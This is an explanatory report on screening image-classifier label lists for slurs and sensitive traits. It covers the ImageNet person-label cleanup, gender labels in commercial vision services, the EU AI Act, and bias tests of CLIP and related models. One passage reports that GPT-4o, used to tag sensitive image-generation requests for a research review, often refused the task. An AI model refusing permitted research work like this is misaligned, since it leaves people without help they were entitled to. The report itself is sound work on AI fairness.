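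The second stage dealt with labels for things that a photograph cannot show. No one can tell from a picture whether someone is a philanthropist, so a classifier trained on pictures with that label can only learn what people expect philanthropists to look like. Similarly, the pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

To find such labels, Yang and colleagues used imageability, a measure from psychology of how easily a word brings an image to mind. Crowd workers rated each of the 1,239 safe synsets from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The researchers mixed in 20 words with obvious answers, such as "skier" (5) and "agnostic" (1), and dropped any worker whose root mean square error on them reached 2. This would exclude anyone who answered 3 every time, since they would be off by exactly 2 on each word. The researchers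 collected ratings for each synset until three in a row fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones, which took 8.8 ratings on average.

The median score was 2.60. Yang and colleagues set the cut-off at 4, which kept "skier" (4.50) and "cashier" (4.20) and excluded "bookworm" (3.77). This left 158 synsets, with 133,697 images.

Developers need to know whether a camera can capture what a label describes, and imageability measures this imperfectly. "Daughter" scored the maximum of 5.0 and "sister" scored 4.6, probably because people with a daughter or a sister picture her easily. Unfamiliar words scored low whatever they meant. "Cotter", which means a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

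The researchers also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe synsets. It was right 63.8% of the time on labels that scored 4 or more and 53.0% on the rest, and the correlation between score and accuracy was weak (0.23). The low-scoring label "Ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times) reached 89% because its pictures were largely of old artefacts. So good accuracy on a label does not show that it describes something visible.

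### What became of the cleaned list

In March 2021, ImageNet announced that it had removed 2,702 synsets for people from the full collection and left the 1,000-label version unchanged. That figure is slightly too high, since the number of synsets for people fell from 2,832 to 158, a drop of 2,674, and the total number of labels also fell by 2,674.

In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found that 25,593 pictures from deleted categories were still in the dataset under other labels, because many pictures had carried more than one. Some pictures from "lover" now appeared under "bosom". The 158 surviving categories included "friend" and "stranger", which nobody can verify from a photograph. The category "model" consisted almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, a problem that a screen of the words alone will miss because the word "model" is harmless.

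They also checked which version of ImageNet developers had used for 65 models in a popular online library. Only one used the cleaned version, although 20 of the models were trained after its release. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which the official site no longer offered, and most of the rest used copies that Google and Microsoft had adapted for themselves. There seems to be no later count, though *Words, Spaces and Generative AI* says that models trained on the old data are still in use.

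Offensive labels in a pretrained model matter less if a developer replaces them, because the finished classifier can no longer return the old words. But a developer who keeps the original labels may be releasing slurs with the model, so the label file is worth checking, whatever the model's description says about its training data.

### A procedure for other label lists

A developer can begin by comparing every label, with all its synonyms, against published lists of slurs. A person should review each match before any label is deleted, because word lists contain words with innocent uses, and a program that looks for "cock" inside longer words will flag "peacock", "cockroach" and "cocker spaniel". Word lists also miss insults made from ordinary words, such as "loser". There appear to be no published error rates for word lists applied to image labels, so finding no matches is weak evidence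 that none of the labels are offensive.

Developers next check what each label means. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. WordNet lists "snake" as both an animal and a treacherous person. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) dropped the second meaning because nobody used it when describing pictures. A classifier with a fixed label set learns whichever meaning its training pictures show, but users see only the word, so a label with a harmless meaning can still need a clearer name.

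Developers have to repeat the check in every language the product uses, on the words that will appear on the screen. The German word for "bottle", "Flasche", is also an insult for a useless person, which someone reading only the English list would not notice.

The choice of readers probably matters more than their number. Yang and colleagues cite research in which ratings of swear words varied with the rater's gender and race, and other work that found differences between native and non-native speakers. *VModA* (2025), a study of image moderation, found wrong labels in existing datasets and suggested that the original annotators may not have known the derogatory terms for particular groups.

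If one person in ten knows that a certain word is a slur, there is a 73% chance that nobody on a panel of three randomly chosen people will know, and a 28% chance with a panel of twelve. One reader from the group that the word insults will usually do better than either panel. Yang and colleagues used students, a narrow pool for this purpose, and do not report how often the students agreed.

The developer should also record each decision, along with the meaning considered, the reason and the date, so that the next person to add labels doesn't have to guess at the rules. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), for example, used written criteria to exclude classes and images, including content "broadly considered insensitive or offensive". Twelve people cleaned the data in batches, and a different person then checked each batch.

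The list needs rereading from time to time because the meanings of words change. Yang and colleagues called their 1,239 labels safe only for the time being and planned to let visitors to the ImageNet site report unsafe ones. A product team could reread its list whenever it adds labels or a language, and perhaps once a year regardless.

The table applies these steps to eight labels.

| Label | What the check finds | Decision |
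|---|---|---|
| "crane" | A bird and a machine, both harmless | Keep both, under names that tell them apart |
| "lightweight" | A wrestler, or a person of little significance | Keep the first meaning, shown as "lightweight wrestler" |
| "snake" | An animal, or a treacherous person | Keep the animal only, and test the label on images of people |
| "gorilla" | Harmless on its proper object | Keep, and test on images of people |
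| "loser" | An insult without any warning in its definition | Remove |
| "slovenly woman" | Shares a synset with a sexual slur | Remove the whole synset, since the plain phrase is insulting too |
| "Zen Buddhist" | A sensitive category | Hold until the team has a policy on religion |
| "philanthropist" | Flattering, but not visible in a picture | Remove |

Developers should keep at least one neutral label for people, such as "person". If they remove every label for people, a classifier that must choose from the list may mislabel portraits as animals or objects.

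### Language models as screeners

Researchers now use language models for some of this reading. The closest published case is *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026), which required a set of unambiguous names for ImageNet classes. Its rules excluded offensive words, brands, plurals and words with several meanings, leaving 224 of 384 candidates. A language model checked these judgements, and the paper states that no human raters validated them. For *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), a language model labelled a collection of icons and flagged those with offensive or sensitive content, which the researchers excluded.

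Neither paper was designed to test the screening, and the best available figure for its accuracy comes from a different task. In *T2ISafety* (2025), three language models voted on how to categorise written requests to image generators, and their answers matched human labels about 94% of the time on a random sample. However, a model can have high overall agreement and still miss every offensive label. If 5% of a label list is offensive, a model that passes every label will agree with human readers 95% of the time.

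A language model used to screen labels may also refuse the task. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to tag requests by theme, and in sensitive categories such as child harm, the model often replied that it could not do the task. Newer models may refuse less often, but a developer can treat any refusal as a flag and pass the label to a person.

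It would be easy to test how well a language model screens labels, because Yang and colleagues published the identifiers of the synsets they rejected and kept. Someone could give a model the same 2,832 entries and count how many of the 438 offensive ones it misses. The test might overstate the model's ability, since the list has been public since 2019 and may have been in its training data. Until such a test is run, language models seem most useful for tedious work such as listing every meaning of a word in twenty languages. People should still read every label the model flags and a sample of those it doesn't.

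### The objection that classifying people is itself the fault

Crawford and Paglen think that this kind of screening does not address the main problem. They argue that a training set assumes categories such as "debtor" or "snob" are fixed and universal, and that each has an essence that shows in a person's appearance. They compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. Because somebody always has to decide what a picture of a person means, they argue, no set of labels is neutral, and "deleting offensive terms" is not an easy fix. They did welcome ImageNet's clean-up as a first step, according to The Art Newspaper (2019). Luccioni and Crawford repeat the argument against the cleaned version, asking why a woman holding a child should be labelled a "mother", or a person hanging up laundry a "washerwoman".

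Yang and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a "safe" label is only a word that does not offend, and that inferring it from a picture may still be impossible, useless or unethical. But they would judge each use separately, and they suggest that identifying swimmers for safety monitoring might be justified.

Michael Lyons replied more sharply in *Excavating “Excavating AI”* (2020). He helped make one of the collections that Crawford and Paglen criticise, a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions, and he objects that they lump together very different collections. Lyons and colleagues had photographed volunteers, with their consent, to study how people perceive expressions. They described the expressions as posed and never claimed that the pictures showed what the women felt. Lyons also accuses Crawford and Paglen of a double standard, because they exhibited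 these faces without asking the women. His first objection is a fair complaint about how far their argument generalises, but it does not defend ImageNet's labels for people, some of which Lyons himself calls "bizarre and demeaning".

Researchers who measure bias need someone to record which pictures show Black people before they can test whether a classifier gives animal labels to Black people more often than to white people. Girrbach and colleagues accept that no set of racial categories can be objectively valid, but use one because they need it for their audit. *HumaniBench* (2025), a test of models that handle images and text, likewise records perceived race and gender only to detect bias, and tells annotators not to guess when they are unsure. These labels describe how a person looks to others, and developers can keep them in the test data without making them labels the product can return.

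The objection seems right about "snob" and "debtor", but much too broad if it also covers "swimmer", since a picture can show someone swimming. It suggests that developers ask, for each label, what in the picture would make it true. Many labels for kinds of people can't be checked this way but could be replaced with a related label that can. For example, a developer can check "holding a child" against a picture, but not "mother". Yang and colleagues tentatively suggest the same kind of change for a label they kept, replacing "basketball player" with a label for a person interacting with a basketball.

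## Deciding whether to label gender, race, religion or occupation

After a developer removes the slurs, the label list may still contain "woman", "Black", "Muslim" and "lawyer". These words are not insults, and users may want to search for them. But "Black" and "Muslim" are sensitive categories. Such labels describe personal traits, such as race, religion or sexual orientation, and can cause offence or harm when software infers them from a picture. The students who screened ImageNet marked many of these labels "sensitive", but the mark does not settle what a product should do with them. Gender and occupation labels raise much the same question.

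### Why withdraw a label that insults nobody

The trait may not be visible in an image, which was also the objection to the label "philanthropist". A classifier that returns "Muslim" bases the label on clothes such as headscarves, which many Muslims don't wear and some non-Muslims do.

The guess may also be wrong. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder tested commercial services on more than 2,000 Instagram pictures found through hashtags such as #transman and #nonbinary. The services misgendered trans men about 30% of the time and non-binary people every time, according to Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis*. The services have changed since then, and newer models may be more accurate for trans men. But retraining cannot make a classifier label non-binary people correctly if it can output only "male" or "female".

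A correct guess can do harm too, and a more accurate classifier makes this problem worse. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, point out that labelling people as members of a group can expose them to violence, surveillance or the loss of a job. A gay man, for example, may be out to his friends but not to his employer.

### What Google and Microsoft removed

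In February 2020, Google removed "man" and "woman" from the labels of its Cloud Vision service. According to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, a spokesperson said the reason was that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the service would instead return a neutral label such as "person". But in August 2021, the service labelled none of Barlas and colleagues' portraits "person". Google does not seem to have announced a reversal of the policy, but a developer who depends on it in 2026 should check by running some portraits through the service.

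*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) noted that Amazon's service was still predicting "male" or "female" from faces in April 2021.

Microsoft announced a broader withdrawal in June 2022, in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. It said its Face service would stop inferring emotional states, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. It closed these features to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023. Its main worry was misuse, including stereotyping and unfair denial of services. It added that experts do not agree on what "emotions" are, and that the link between expression and feeling varies across regions and groups of people. Microsoft kept the features for some accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

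The retirement has turned out narrower than announced. As of May 2026, Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data* lists only emotion and gender as retired. The other attributes are "limited", and a customer with a "responsible use case" can email the Face team to ask for them. Microsoft's change log, which runs to March 2026, records no reversal. However, another Microsoft page still lists gender and age among the attributes returned for each face by version 3.2 of Image Analysis, a sister service. That page may just be out of date.

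Image Analysis also writes one-sentence captions, which are gendered by default. Microsoft says customers can turn on a setting that replaces "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" with "person". As of 2026, Microsoft's Face service will not return a person's gender, but Image Analysis captions will call the same person "a woman" unless the customer opts out. Microsoft's *Image Analysis transparency note* tells customers to avoid using the service for gender classification, and presents the caption setting as a choice for products that serve blind people.

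The gender-neutral setting also has faults. In *Bug for gender neutral caption*, a user called mm reported the caption "a person with her eyes closed", in which the software had replaced the noun but not the pronoun. Replacing "boy" with "person" also hides that the picture shows a child. Still, the gendered default seems hard to defend, since Microsoft acknowledges in its *Overview* of alt text that captions occasionally call a man "woman" or a grown woman "girl", and recommends the version with the neutral option. Microsoft will shut down Image Analysis on 25 September 2028 and suggests generative models among the replacements, so customers who move will need to check how the new model handles gender.

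### Stereotypes made of correct labels

Withdrawing the labels "man" and "woman" does not stop a classifier from treating men and women differently. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues ran the official portraits of members of the 115th US Congress, which first sat in January 2017, through Google Cloud Vision. The portraits were very uniform, since everyone in them had the same job, wore business clothes and faced the camera. They sorted the labels into categories and estimated how many of each kind women and men received, controlling for age, party and race (coded only as white or non-white).

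Women received an average of 5.3 labels about physical traits, compared with 1.8 for men. Men received an average of 4.7 labels about occupation, compared with 3 for women. The service gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and almost none of the men, though 97% of the men had visible hair. "Television presenter" was the only occupation it gave to women more often than to men. Men were more likely to get "white collar worker", "spokesperson" or "military officer". The service also labelled some of the women "girl", though nobody in the group was younger than 34.

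Most labels of this kind are correct. Schwemmer and colleagues also collected 198,170 images that the politicians had tweeted, and had crowd workers check the labels on 9,250 of them. The workers generally accepted the labels that Google's service had returned with a score of at least 0.75, and rejected labels that the researchers had taken from other images. The bias comes from which of the many fitting labels the service returns. Neither a slur list nor an accuracy test will catch it, because a label such as "hairstyle" can be both inoffensive and correct.

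The label "smile" was less accurate. The researchers counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men as smiling, but the service gave the label to more than 90% of the women and less than 25% of the men. Nearly all of the errors were smiling men the service failed to label. The researchers found many expressions hard to judge and recommend avoiding labels this ambiguous.

Google's service also missed women more often than men. Its person detector found 85.8% of the men and 75.5% of the women in the portraits. In the tweeted images, it found 45.3% of the men and 25.8% of the women that human coders saw.

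Amazon's and Microsoft's services showed similar biases on the portraits. Amazon's labelled men "attorney" and "executive" and women "kid". Microsoft's returned "cake" and "kitchen" for women when neither was in the picture. The researchers found no substantial effect of race on the kinds of label, but they divided everyone into white and non-white, which could hide differences between smaller groups.

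Schwemmer and colleagues collected their data before Google removed its gender labels, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study using the same portraits. Removing those labels would not have solved the problem by itself, because "hairstyle" and "television presenter" are not gender labels.

The service evidently guessed occupations from appearance, since it returned a range of jobs for people who were all legislators. As with "mother", a developer can replace such labels with labels for visible things, such as "suit" or "microphone". "Hairstyle" is harder to replace because someone choosing a haircut may want to search for it. A better fix for that label is to make the classifier recognize men's hairstyles too.

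### When removing a label adds a harm

Katzman and colleagues distinguish four representational harms in image tagging. A system can demean a group, for example by labelling a religious group's wedding clothes "costume", or stereotype it, for example by labelling female doctors "nurse". It erases a group when it fails to recognise the group or things important to it, such as when it has labels for Christian objects but none for a menorah. It reifies a group when it treats the group as natural and fixed, such as when it assumes that there are two genders and that both are visible.

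The paper adds that a system can harm individuals by denying them the chance to say for themselves who they are. It is a conceptual analysis, so it doesn't estimate how common or severe each harm is, but it explains why a repair for one harm can cause another. The table applies the four types of harm to some common repairs.

| Change | Harm it reduces | Harm it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "man" and "woman" | Reifying | Erasing, if a search for women finds nothing |
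| Add labels for more genders or races | Erasing | Reifying, since the classifier still judges by appearance |
| Remove "menorah" because the classifier misapplies it | Demeaning | Erasing |
| Give Black and white football players the same mix of labels | Stereotyping | Erasing, if the labels hide real differences in their experience |
| Remove sexual images | Demeaning and stereotyping | Erasing, as when Tumblr's ban on adult content also removed posts from queer communities |

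In 2018, WIRED searched Google Photos for "black man" and got black-and-white photographs, apparently because the app matched "black" to the colours of the picture. Users could not find pictures of Black men by searching for them, which looks like erasure. The test does not show whether Google had suppressed labels for race, as it had blocked "gorilla", or had never trained the app to use them. No one seems to have published a repeat of that search on the current app.

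This matters less in a family album, where users know the people in the pictures and can often find them by name, than in a news archive. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a picture of women suffragists marching, which a system labels "people", "walking" and "street". The labels are correct, but they leave out what the march was about. An archive can avoid this without having a classifier predict anyone's gender, because the photographer probably identified the marchers in the caption. The erasure objection is strongest when nobody will supply the missing word, as is often the case for blind users.

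### What blind users lose

Blind people use screen readers, which read a page aloud, including any alt text (a written description attached to an image). Most people who post photographs don't write alt text, so in 2016 Facebook began generating it automatically. According to Hanley and colleagues, the company chose its labels from the things that 30 people had picked out as prominent in a random collection of photographs. It took the 200 most frequent concepts and removed 103 of them, including those for gender, because they were open to dispute, hard to define visually or hard for software to learn.

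The remaining 97 included "beard" and "jewelry", from which a listener may still guess gender. Facebook showed a label only if the classifier was about 80% confident, and required up to 98% for a few sensitive labels. A representative said the system might mention race if its confidence was high enough. A confidence threshold addresses only the risk of a wrong guess. If a trait isn't visible, a score of 98% mostly shows that the label matches what the people who labelled the training pictures would have chosen.

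The descriptions were cautious and often of little use. The system described a photograph of President Kennedy's car in Dallas, taken moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car". Chancey Fleet, an accessibility advocate, called the tool "famously useless in the blind community". In 2021 Facebook raised the number of concepts to 1,200 but did not say whether its policy on gender or race had changed.

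Blind users want different things. Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 screen reader users who were Black, Indigenous, people of colour, non-binary or transgender. The interviewees wanted to know more about people's appearance than descriptions usually included, but were wary of putting this information in every description. Software is especially likely to mislabel people in these groups, so their interest in more detail is good evidence against suppressing all such labels.

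The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York has a workable compromise. Hanley and colleagues report that it describes skin tone when it is clearly visible, but names an ethnic group only when staff know it. Sina Bahram, who advised the museum as a consultant, says that skin colour "can be seen" while ethnicity is "inferred". Blind visitors can then draw their own conclusions, as sighted visitors do.

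This rule would be harder to apply automatically. Museum staff can look up who is in a portrait, but that isn't practical for the roughly 350 million images a day that Facebook was receiving. A classifier may also misjudge skin tone in poor light. Still, the rule seems better than guessing race or leaving out appearance. A company can also apply it in one product and not another. Katzman and colleagues suggest that a social media platform might remove labels that stereotype people, while the makers of a tool for blind users might decide that erasure is the worse harm.

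### What the EU AI Act prohibits

European Union law limits some of these choices. Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act prohibits systems that use biometric data to categorise people individually and infer certain traits. Software derives biometric data from a person's body or behaviour, such as their facial features. The law firm Wiggin quotes the list of traits as race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. The list does not include gender, age or occupation.

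*Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a social media platform that guesses people's sexual orientation from their photos and then shows them advertisements to match.

One exception covers categorisation that is a purely technical and necessary part of another commercial service. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a face filter that lets shoppers preview a product on themselves. Another exception covers labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets.

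The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An EU regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It left this ban in place and added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

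Most photo tagging appears to fall outside Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act. "Beach" does not categorise a person, "menorah" names an object, and "woman" and "lawyer" describe traits that the article does not list. A label such as "Black man" is riskier if the classifier infers race from a face, because the article does not require the inference to serve a further purpose, such as advertising. Photo storage works without the label, which weakens any argument that the label is exempt as part of that service. It is less clear whether the article covers "Muslim" when the classifier relies on a headscarf, because clothing may not count as biometric data. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on a photo-tagging product.

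Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a label this ban doesn't cover may still be illegal under other laws, including the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* explains that the exception for datasets leaves room for work that supports demographic representation or prevents discrimination. A developer who never shows users a label for race should therefore still be able to test for bias by recording perceived race in a lawfully acquired set of photographs.

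## Testing the classifier on images of people

Words such as "gorilla" and "dog" stay on the label list even after careful screening, so the developer still has to check whether the classifier applies them to people. The direct way is to run it on photographs of people with recorded skin tone, gender and age, and count the bad labels. Researchers have published several tests of this kind since 2021, with results ranging from zero to more than 70%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they counted.

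### A protocol for any classifier

*Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) sets out the procedure that is easiest to reuse. The team, who worked at Meta, wanted a test that developers could run on any image classifier, with results they could compare across models. The test counts harmful label associations, which are cases where a classifier gives a person an animal or crime label from a fixed list.

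The first step is to sort the classifier's labels into types. Goyal and colleagues did this by hand for ImageNet's labels.

| Type | ImageNet labels | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Human | "face", "people" | Correct |
| Possibly human | "makeup", "beard", "khimar" (a long headscarf) | Recorded, but someone has to look at the picture |
| Non-human | 18 labels, including "gorilla", "ape", "monkey", "animal", "swine", "rat", "slug" and "dog" | Harmful |
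| Possibly non-human | "dog", "cat" | Recorded, since the person may be holding a pet |
| Crime | "prison" | Harmful |

"Dog" appears twice because it counts as harmful only on close-ups of faces, where a pet would not fit in the frame. All other labels count as neither right nor wrong, so a classifier that labels a woman "teapot" gets no penalty.

The second step is to run the classifier on two collections of pictures it was not trained on. One is Casual Conversations, which contains videos of 3,011 paid adult participants from five US cities. According to *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), which introduced the collection, participants gave their own age and gender. Annotators rated their skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Goyal and colleagues took one frame from each of 2,982 videos, using a dark and a bright video of each participant where possible,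 and cropped each frame to the face with a little hair and clothing.

The other collection is Open Images MIAP, a set of more ordinary photographs with a box drawn around each person. The team made a separate picture of each person whose box was at least 100 pixels high and wide, which gave about 43,500 pictures. MIAP's annotators recorded only how old and how masculine or feminine each person looked, not their skin tone or race. A test on MIAP can therefore show that a classifier labels people "gorilla", but not whether this happens more often to Black people.

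In the third step, the developer keeps the top-5 labels for each picture, with their scores. The developer then calculates, for each group of people, the percentage of pictures with at least one label of a given type above a given threshold. Suppose a man's top-5 includes "face" at 0.62, "beard" at 0.15 and "ape" at 0.12. With a threshold of 0.1, the picture counts toward three types, which are human ("face"), possibly human ("beard") and harmful ("ape"). With a threshold of 0.2, it counts only as human.

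Goyal and colleagues argue that a test should use these scores because a mistake the classifier is sure of is worse than one with a score of 0.02, which a product could ignore. But a classifier is useless if its threshold is so high that it never returns a label. They therefore report results at several thresholds and leave the choice of threshold to the product's developers.

### Results of the protocol

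Goyal and colleagues present most of their results as charts, but *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), from an overlapping team at Meta, gives numbers for the same test on Casual Conversations, with a threshold of 0.1. It compares models that learned from labelled pictures with "self-supervised" models, which learn from pictures alone. Because self-supervised models don't return labels, the researchers trained every model further on the same labelled part of ImageNet.

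The table shows how often each model gave a face at least one non-human label.

| Initial training | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 2.3% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet, without labels | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| A billion Instagram pictures, without labels | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
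| The same, with a much larger model | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% |

The model that learned from labels did worst, and it gave animal labels most often to lighter-skinned women. The second result is surprising given the history of these errors, but the total counts "dog" and "slug" the same as "gorilla", and the paper doesn't break it down by animal. A group with a low total could still be getting the most offensive label. Developers who use this protocol should report each harmful label separately.

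The same model gave "face" or "people" to only 37% of darker-skinned women and 18% of lighter-skinned men, although every picture was a close-up of a face. Failing to recognise a person was far more common than labelling one an animal. The largest Instagram model did much better but still gave a human label to only 57% of darker-skinned men, compared with 93% of darker-skinned women.

On MIAP, by contrast, Goyal and colleagues found that the models trained on Instagram pictures were among the worst, mainly because of non-human labels, while the model trained on ImageNet without labels was still the best. A developer who had tested only on faces would have chosen the wrong model. In their summary, Goyal and colleagues credit self-supervised training in general with the fewest harmful labels. This overstates the result, because one of the two main self-supervised models did badly on the more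 realistic pictures.

*DINOv2* (2023), which introduced a newer self-supervised model, repeated the face test on 2,955 pictures. For both DINOv2 and the largest Instagram model, the rate of non-human labels rounded to 0.0% in every group. Two pictures were labeled "prison", and both had bars in the background that looked like prison bars. Developers should look at the picture behind every harmful label that a test turns up, because the label alone doesn't show such details.

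The earlier team had retrained each whole network on the ImageNet labels. The DINOv2 researchers' only change was to leave the network as it was and train just a final layer on top. With this method, the large Instagram model gave a human label to 87% of darker-skinned men, up from 57%. The underlying model was the same, so most of the difference probably comes from how each team turned it into a classifier. A good published result for a pretrained model is therefore weak evidence about a product built on it, and the developer has to test the finished classifier.

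A result of 0.0% on about 3,000 faces also can't rule out a rare error. The test may leave out some of the hardest pictures, because Goyal and colleagues cropped the faces with an automatic detector, which found no face in 29 videos. If the detector fails more often on dark faces in poor light, it excludes the pictures that are most important to test.

### OpenAI's test of CLIP

OpenAI tested CLIP in 2021, before Meta published its protocol. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had the model classify 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces roughly balanced by race, gender and age. CLIP chose from 21 labels. Fourteen named a race and gender, and the other seven were the four animal and three crime labels that Birhane and colleagues later reused.

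CLIP gave 4.9% of the FairFace pictures one of the four animal labels. The rate was about 14% for people labeled Black in the dataset and under 8% for every other racial group.

| FairFace category | Animal label | Crime label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
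| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The animal labels fit the familiar pattern, with Black faces getting them most often. The 95% confidence interval for Black faces appears to be 12.6% to 16.4%, well above the other groups' rates, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The crime labels don't fit the pattern, since white and Indian people got them most often. One possible reason is that CLIP was bad at recognising white people as white. In a separate test by OpenAI, it got the race right for only 58% of white faces, compared with 91% for everyone else. If none of the race labels matched a white face well, an offensive label was more likely to score highest.

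CLIP gave a crime label to 16.5% of images of men and 9.8% of images of women. For people aged 20 or under, it gave a crime label to about 18% of images and an animal label to about 14%.

The researchers suspected that the label set was partly responsible, so they added the label "child" and ran the test again. The share of pictures with an animal or crime label fell from 35.0% to 4.3% for ages 3 to 9 and from 29.5% to 14.7% for ages 10 to 19. For people in their thirties, it barely changed (13.9% to 13.4%). The drop is an effect of forced choice, because the original labels described men and women and none fit a six-year-old.

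Adding the label "child" thus removed most of the harmful labels given to young children, without any retraining. The 35.0% rate therefore depended on the label set as well as on CLIP. A developer should run the test with the label set that the product will use, and repeat it whenever that set changes. The published table covers only age, so it doesn't show whether adding "child" also narrowed the gap between Black faces and the rest.

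Later models of the same type did much better on the animal labels. *DataComp* (2023) repeated the test on CLIP-style models trained on other collections of web pictures, and the highest rate of non-human labels in any group was 0.1%. But some of these models, which were trained on pictures with blurred faces, classified about 21% of Black men, 19% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men as women, an error that a developer checking only the animal labels would have missed.

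Agarwal and colleagues also showed how much the threshold affects the labels, using portraits of members of Congress and a list of 300 occupations. With a threshold of 4%, the top labels were "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman", all roughly accurate. At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A product with the higher threshold would hide these labels, but the associations would still be in the model, and the labels could appear if someone later lowered the threshold to return more labels per photo.

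### Why one study reports a rate of 73%

Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), also at Meta, reported the highest published rates in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*. They tested several versions of CLIP and a newer vision-language model, BLIP-2, on both editions of Casual Conversations, the second of which has 5,567 participants from seven countries. The models chose from the 1,000 ImageNet labels plus "people" and "face".

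On average, the models made what the researchers call a harmful prediction for 72.9% of faces with the darkest skin type, compared with 21.6% of faces with lighter skin. For BLIP-2, the rates were 44.5% and 6.7%. The study doesn't show that these models label most dark-skinned people as monkeys.

The researchers counted a prediction as harmful if at least three of its top five labels were on their harmful list, which has 18 kinds of monkey and ape, plus "cockroach" and "pig". The classifier has only two labels for humans, "face" and "people", so even when these rank first and second, the other three of the top five must be non-human labels. A tight crop of a face shows little clothing or background for those labels to match. Of the labels left, macaques and marmosets are probably among the closest to a human face. They also look alike, so when one scores well, the others tend to as well.

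The table applies three ways of counting to three invented faces.

| Top-5 labels and scores | Top label harmful | Any harmful label at 0.1 or more | Most labels harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "face" 0.60, "people" 0.25, "macaque" 0.04, "langur" 0.03, "marmoset" 0.02 | No | No | Yes |
| "gorilla" 0.45, "face" 0.30, "people" 0.15, "sweatshirt" 0.04, "lipstick" 0.02 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "face" 0.55, "gorilla" 0.20, "people" 0.12, "sweatshirt" 0.05, "sunglasses" 0.03 | No | Yes | No |

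The majority rule flags the first face, which the model got right, and passes the second, which has "gorilla" as its top label. So the rule can both overstate the problem and miss the worst cases. A developer should count the errors that users could run into. If an app displays every label above 0.1, the middle column is the right one to use. If it stores all five labels for search, any harmful label among them counts, whatever its score, because a search for "gorilla" could bring up the person's photo.

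The remaining evidence is weaker than the headline figures but still worrying. When Hazirbas and colleagues counted only the top label, it was still harmful for some faces, so the majority rule doesn't explain the whole problem. They show these results in a chart but unfortunately don't give the rates in the text. Those rates would have been the most useful numbers in the paper.

The difference between skin tones is probably real too. The researchers used the same rule for everyone, so it couldn't create a gap of 51 percentage points if the models treated all faces alike. It could turn a small difference into a large one, though, for example if dark faces scored only slightly closer to "macaque" than to the other leftover labels. Lighting or camera quality may also have differed between groups. For 245 people (4.4% of participants), the prediction counted as harmful in all their videos, so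 at least some of these results were not due to a single bad frame.

The study also reports that face masks, glasses and beards made harmful predictions much less common. The researchers suggest that the models rely on the mouth and nose when they make these errors. A simpler explanation may be that the models had a correct label to predict. ImageNet has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses" as labels, so one pair of glasses can account for two of the five predicted labels.

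BLIP-2 was about seven times as likely to make a harmful prediction for the darkest skin as for lighter skin, and CLIP about three times as likely, so Hazirbas and colleagues conclude that BLIP-2's disparity is more than twice as bad. But BLIP-2's rate for the darkest skin was well below the average for all the models, and the gap between its two rates was 38 percentage points, compared with 51 for CLIP. BLIP-2 also gave its harmful labels lower scores, so a threshold would remove more of them. The ratio between groups can rise even when the rate of harmful predictions falls for every group, so developers should report each group's rate as well.

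Developers can't reliably infer one model's results from another's. One version of CLIP made harmful predictions for 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 made them for 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men.

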